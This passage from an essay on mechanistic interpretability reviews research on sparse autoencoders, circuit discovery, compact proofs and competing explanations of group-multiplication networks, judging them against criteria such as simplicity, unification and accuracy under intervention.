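A short description can also be impossible to understand, like a compressed file opened in a text editor. So Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to consider how the features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

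They tested description length on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while the sparsest learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes, which can be reused in different digits.

Minimizing description length also discourages some cases of "feature splitting", in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose two concepts each occur in a tenth of texts, independently. An SAE can have one feature for each concept, or three features, for the first concept alone, the second alone and both together. The three-feature version is sparser, with 0.19 active features on average instead of 0.20, but its description is longer, at about 0.954 bits per text instead of 0.938. If the concepts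 nearly always occurred together, the three-feature version would have the shorter description, so a feature for the combination would be worth having.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the switch to description length solved the problems of unwanted splitting and choosing a dictionary size. That is a strong claim to base on a two-concept model, a set of digit images and some arithmetic about GPT-2. As the 2024 paper admits, the method also only chooses among already trained SAEs, and training many of them can take a lot of compute.

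### Whether SAE features are easy to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main doubt about SAEs is that their explanations may be ad hoc and easy to vary. They cite a 2024 study by Dan Braun and colleagues, which found that some features that help an SAE reconstruct activations have little effect on what the network does next. One could change these features' values while barely affecting the network's performance, just as one could replace Demeter with another goddess in the Greek myth of winter and still predict the same winter. Researchers also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification. MDL-SAEs limit this growth, but a feature can shorten the description of the activations and still do nothing in the network. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning that there is no privileged set of features for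 them to converge on.

Later evidence makes this doubt more serious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained ordinary SAEs on two language models, along with versions in which they froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or only let the decoder's directions move a limited distance from random starting points. The restricted versions did almost as well on the standard tests:

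| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The tests don't distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one, so a good score is weak evidence that the features are the network's own. This doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the restricted versions also learned in the parts that were free to change. In one of them, the directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees.

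Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In a simpler setting where all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. The choice of design therefore strongly affects how many true features an SAE recovers, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to that choice.

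Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a mixed record on practical tasks, which the framework counts under fruitfulness. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can steer a language model towards a chosen topic while the model still follows instructions in fluent English. Steering with an SAE means fixing one of its features at a high value while the model writes. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines did better than SAEs, and prompting the model to include the topic did far better.

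Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels were partly responsible for this. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but still worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, after discarding features with little influence on the model's output. Their result shows that an SAE contains some useful features, but is weak evidence about a typical feature. They also found signs that less sparse SAEs steer well, which is another reason not to treat sparsity as a virtue in its own right.

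### Circuits

A circuit explanation selects some of a network's components and gives a simpler causal model of what they do together. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such a model fits. To check the fit, a researcher groups the network's variables, matches the groups to variables in the simpler model, and tests whether changing a group has the effect that model predicts.

For the network that computes a² − b², the simpler model could have two intermediate variables, the sum and the difference. A researcher runs the network on 7 and 4, whose difference is 3, and copies the activations that supposedly hold the difference into a run on 5 and 3. The sum in that run is still 8, so the simpler model predicts 8 × 3 = 24. If the network returns the predicted answer in many swaps like this, the explanation has passed a demanding test.

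A network is a causal model of itself, so a complicated enough abstraction will always fit. Researchers use three criteria to keep circuits small but adequate. Below, M is the whole network, C is the circuit and F is performance on the task.

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone behaves like the whole network, so F(C) is close to F(M). This is the behavioural kind of faithfulness.
- Completeness: the two still behave alike after the researcher removes the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
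- Minimality: every component v matters in some situation. There is a set K of other components in the circuit such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference to F.

The removals are necessary because networks often have backup components that take over when a main component fails. Removing a backup from an intact network has no effect, so a simple test would leave it out of the circuit. But removing the main component from both the circuit and the network would then break the circuit while the network still worked, which violates completeness. Including the backup also satisfies minimality, because it matters once the main component is gone.

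A circuit with 30 components has more than a billion subsets, so testing every subset quickly becomes impossible as circuits grow. Search algorithms therefore find circuits that satisfy the three criteria only approximately, and sometimes no circuit can satisfy them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit circuit analysis with falsifiability and accuracy under intervention, but fail it on unification, co-explanation and nomologicity. Researchers usually look for one circuit for one task and score it on that task, so an explanation of two related tasks that uses shared components gets no more credit than two unrelated circuits. There are also few general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain.

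*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes a similar point by listing coverage as a requirement alongside faithfulness and legibility. A circuit can be faithful on part of a benchmark and fail elsewhere, or be too large to understand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits often fail to generalise and can change with minor experimental choices, and very different circuits can do equally well. Unification may therefore be low not only because researchers overlooked it, but also because a circuit that fails on new inputs for its own task is unlikely to help explain a second one.

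### Agreeing on a measure of simplicity

The first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three proposals for the field is to settle on a measure of simplicity. Researchers could then plot competing explanations by accuracy and simplicity and see which ones are worse on both. The field still had no agreed measure in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues wrote that different methods use incompatible metrics. Their evaluation framework has five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. It doesn't include simplicity, except perhaps as part of human interpretability.

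Gauderis and colleagues developed the proposal further in May 2026. They start from the principle that the best explanation minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. In ordinary science, this guards against fitting noise. Because interpretability researchers have the exact network and no noise to worry about, Gauderis and colleagues instead choose the least complex explanation whose error on each part of the network is at most ε. The hard-to-varyness formula, by contrast, lets an explanation compensate for inaccuracy by being short.

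The preferred explanation can depend on ε. Suppose one explanation takes 100 bits and has an error of 0.05, while another takes 300 bits and has an error of 0.01. A researcher who sets ε at 0.1 should choose the first, and one who sets it at 0.02 should choose the second.

Gauderis and colleagues also accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and abilities. To avoid measuring this complexity directly, they derive an upper bound on it from the network's structure. An algorithm can lower this bound by reorganising the network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. For example, they take a model that classifies animals and their colours with one tangled mechanism and reorganise it into one mechanism for the animal and another for the colour. They prove that, under certain conditions, compressing the structure in this way guarantees more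 concise explanations. This gives researchers a definite quantity to optimise, but they still have to agree on a tolerance and a way of measuring error.

### Explaining many tasks with the same parts

The second proposal is to look for explanations that use shared parts to cover many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "Harry" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". There is evidence that language models reuse induction heads for many tasks, so explaining this component helps explain all of those tasks. Attempts to find the same mechanisms in different models have had mixed results.

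This proposal has broad support in the philosophy of science. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that philosophers have not settled on a single account of explanation, but increasingly agree that good explanations identify stable, reusable structure. It describes parsimony and scope as working together, because such an explanation covers many observations with few principles.

However, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that context-sensitive systems allow less unified explanations. A generalisation holds only under certain background conditions, and the more a system depends on its surroundings, the less often those conditions are met. Some ants forage all day in mild weather but pause at midday when it is hot, so an account of their foraging has to include temperature. Stein and Raidl expect biology to have less general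 explanations than physics for this reason.

Stein and Raidl show that the training of neural networks is context-sensitive too, because it depends on the training data and its order. In one experiment they cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. But they leave open whether this sensitivity prevents unified explanations of training, and they don't discuss the circuits of trained networks. A sensitive training process could still produce the same few mechanisms repeatedly. Their paper gives a reason to expect limits on unification, but no evidence that researchers have reached them.

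### Finding general laws

Third, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that the field derive general laws. They borrow the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband's distinction between nomothetic sciences, which look for laws, and idiographic ones, which describe particular cases. Physics is their standard example of a nomothetic science, and they say people often class biology as idiographic. They worry that listing all the features in a model is like naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They hope laws will come from research on how structures form during training and from the broader science of deep learning.

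Laws alone would not be enough to explain something. *From Observation to Insight* repeats a classic objection to the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Only the first calculation explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by also requiring a causal mechanism. They value laws because they make explanations shorter and connect them.

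Mechanistic interpretability may not need laws at all. Biology has made enormous progress with few exceptionless laws, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own example of a unifying explanation is the biological principle that genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to protein. They grant that a field can have an established way of working without seeking laws, but argue that law-seeking fields have historically progressed faster. They offer no evidence for this. Even if they are right, the subject matter could be responsible. If physical systems depend less on context, as Stein and Raidl suggest, physicists would find general laws more easily and also make faster progress. A field whose subject depends more on context might then gain little by copying them.

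Stein and Raidl describe a kind of study that would help settle this. Researchers would take an explanation of how a network learns, vary the training data and its order, and see how far the explanation still holds. Stein and Raidl know of no such study. Researchers could test a circuit in the same way, by retraining the network on different data and checking whether the circuit reappears.

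## Whether the virtues can decide between rival explanations of one network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest. A compact proof uses an explanation that researchers have found by other means to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. If the explanation is good, the proof should take much less computation than running the network on every input, and the proved share should be close to the true one. The method therefore measures accuracy and simplicity together.

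### How a compact proof works

A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can lower the bound but never push it above the true accuracy. One trivial verifier returns zero without computing anything. Another runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Like the straightforward explanation, this brute-force proof is perfectly accurate but compresses nothing.

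Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give each number in the list a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of one in the number, and then copy the most heavily weighted number. They turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths:

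| Proof | Proved accuracy (mean) | Operations (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |

Brute force checks all 16.8 million possible lists. The cubic proof uses two facts about the network, that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the calculation splits into a few separate paths. It therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the range of numbers. The sub-cubic proof also uses how the weights depend on the numbers' size, which lets it treat all sufficiently small numbers as a single worst case.

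Shorter proofs use more of the explanation but give looser bounds, because the explanation is only approximately true of the network and a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. This suggests that the method is sensitive to how faithful the explanation is, not just to whether the outputs are right.

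The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding the worst case of a sum, the sub-cubic proof would have given a bound of only 0.349 with about the same amount of computation. So a low bound can mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a good way to use it in a proof.

For larger networks, the main obstacle is that unexplained errors compound. If each of four factors may be up to 10% too large, a worst-case bound must allow for a product up to 46% too large, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they approximated each matrix in the weighting step separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest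 replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to other small networks. For example, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues bounded the error of networks trained on modular arithmetic. In May 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem.

### Matrices or cosets

The dispute that opens Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper is about networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five cards is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. Doing one permutation and then another always gives the same result as some single permutation. The 120 permutations, with this way of combining them, form the group S₅. The network receives two permutations and must identify the single permutation that they combine to make. It has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on one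 input to a number that depends on the other, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the output.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. For example, one can assign a 2 × 2 matrix to every rotation so that multiplying the matrices for 30° and 40° gives the matrix for 70°. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, and S₅ has several, some with larger matrices. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two. To score each possible answer, it then multiplies the product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. For a rotation by θ this sum is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is 0. In the example, the candidate 60° would leave a rotation of 10° and score about 1.97, while the correct answer, 70°, would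 leave no rotation and score 2.

Their evidence was strong. The scores predicted from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they replaced the output scores with these predicted scores, the error on test data fell by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrix in the hidden layer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different mechanism. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 permutations that move the first card to position 5 form a coset in S₅. Two permutations in a row move the first card to position 5 exactly when the first permutation moves it to some position k and the second moves the card at k to position 5.

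A neuron can detect this by addition. For example, the first permutation might contribute −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where it sends the card, and the second 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which position it moves to position 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions match, so a non-zero total rules the coset out. The neuron turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each starting and finishing position, and together they identify the answer.

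Stander and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the neurons of 128 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers, 1 and −1. They also tested a surprising prediction. If a neuron detects totals that differ from zero, the network should work better when it drops the minus sign from negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. When they made this change, the network's already tiny error shrank further.

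### A structure that implies both observations

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the networks and found structure that both teams had missed. (Jaburi also co-authored the virtues framework.) The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its four corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ(g) is the matrix for the permutation g. For S₅, the most common ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

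An input g contributes a number of the form aᵀρ(g)b to a neuron, where a is a fixed vector and b belongs to the ρ-set. The matrix ρ(g) moves b, and the number is how far the result points along a. This number is a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for all permutations that send b to the same place, which form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a neuron's input with both properties must have this form.

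Their account adds how the neurons work together. For inputs x and y, the score of a candidate answer z is

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

The sum runs over all 25 pairs of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set, with one neuron per pair, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the matrices only shuffle the vectors, relabelling the vectors shows that the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The network therefore treats every pair of inputs the same way, up to a relabelling of the answers. A verifier can check an idealised network of this form in one run, where brute force would need 14,400.

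The verifier then compares the idealised network with the real one. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 10 points in the idealised network. If that lead can be at most 6 points smaller in the real network, the real network must also be right. If it might be 12 points smaller, the verifier counts the input as a failure, even though the real network may get it right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The ρ-set verifier proved a mean lower bound of 50.4% on accuracy in 0.75 seconds, while brute force proved 100% in 2.20 seconds. The verifier's bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the explanation, and their mean bound was 91.7%. These networks account for nearly all of the 50.4%, so the verifier proved almost nothing about the other 45. In many of those, the vector a varied between neurons or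 some of the pairs were missing.

A verifier based on the coset account proved nothing about any network.

### Comparing the three accounts

The matrix account lacks its central step because Chughtai and colleagues don't explain how neurons that can only add their inputs and discard negative results multiply matrices. This makes the account weak as a causal mechanism, and giving a causal mechanism is a condition of validity, not just a virtue. The account is also easy to vary, because any method of multiplying the matrices would fit.

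The coset account describes a mechanism that neurons can carry out, but it is easy to vary because it doesn't determine which numbers the network uses or how it weights the results at the output. Many sets of numbers cancel in the right cases, but some of them would also leave the total close to zero in the wrong cases, and a network that used those would perform badly. The ρ-set account is more precise and harder to vary because it ties the numbers and the output weights together, and changing one independently would break the symmetry that makes the short proof possible.

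It also does best on unification. It implies both earlier observations and explains why, in the 2023 results, networks learned one of S₅'s two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete mechanism needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues built their account from the weights of finished networks, yet it also explains this fact about training.

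The coset account made a successful prediction about negative totals, which gives it some claim to fruitfulness. However, Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was false, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these interventions therefore supports the account only weakly, although failing them could have refuted it.

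Scope, however, favors the two earlier observations, which held in all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues examined. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of those networks. A researcher who wants a statement that is true of every network should therefore prefer the observations. The ρ-set account is better for explaining how a particular network gets its answers, if the network fits it, but no account is complete for the other 45.

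The proofs are less decisive than the gap between 50.4% and zero suggests. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, although a tight one is strong evidence for it. They had to turn the informal coset account into a verifier themselves, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

On balance, the ρ-set account does better on the virtues for the networks it fits. But the dispute moved forward because Wu and colleagues examined the weights more closely, not because anyone scored the two existing accounts. They did this before the framework appeared, so the case shows that the virtues are consistent with a conclusion one of the framework's authors had already reached, but not that they would have led anyone to it.

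### When two explanations tie

Sometimes the virtues can't pick one explanation, even in principle. In response to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposal, a revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts explanatory virtues as a legitimate source of prior preferences among explanations, but argues that they need not single one out. Its example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some components and sets the others to 0. The table shows the output of the network and of each circuit, first in normal operation and then when an experimenter forces one component to 1.

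| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In normal operation, three circuits match the network perfectly. If we prefer the smallest circuits, "A only" and "B only" remain. Swapping A and B changes nothing about the network but turns one of these circuits into the other. So any preference that treats A and B alike, whether for simplicity, unification or anything else, must rank the two circuits equally.

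The last two columns break the tie. Only the circuit with both components predicts what happens under every intervention, but the preference for small circuits, applied to the outputs alone, had eliminated it. The completeness test for circuits would have revealed the mistake.

In this example, better evidence decides between the rival explanations when the virtues cannot. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a backup path may operate only in some contexts. Interventions may also fail to decide between rivals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then tested two candidate algorithms by copying activations between runs. Both passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. Some of these rivals may be parts of one redundant mechanism, as A and B are. Even so,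 someone who found only one of them would have had no sign that there were others.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of search settings affects the circuits found in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went shopping, and Tom gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ann". Mahale searched for circuits with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. He turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and its most important layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

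Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits do carry some information about the network. The study covers only one model and one task, and it compares all defensible settings, not just those that produced the best explanations. Many of the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so accuracy alone would eliminate some of the rivals. Still, the study establishes that a researcher who reports one circuit from one choice of settings has given little reason to believe it over the alternatives.

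### Whether there is one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one ur-explanation, or idealised account of its internal workings. They reach this view by applying the no-miracles argument twice. They first argue from the network's success on new data that there is an ur-explanation to find. They then argue from a researcher's success in predicting the network's activations that the researcher's explanation roughly matches it.

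This is a reasonable argument that an ur-explanation exists and that researchers can get close to it, but it doesn't establish that there is only one. Two incompatible explanations could both predict the activations well, and the argument would then give equal reason to believe each of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique without a step that rules out this possibility.

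They could be right about uniqueness and still face ties between explanations. The network with two paths has one definite causal structure, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can't tell which of three circuits describes it. *Dead Salmons* makes this point to realists in general, arguing that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can also reply that ties are consistent with their view, since they write that no list of criteria can be enough to justify an explanation. But ties weaken their opening complaint that researchers without systematic criteria may have to suspend judgement, because suspending judgement is the right response to a genuine tie. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that survives instead of picking one. For the two-path network before any intervention, researchers would report that either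 path is enough to produce the behaviour and that the data fit both.
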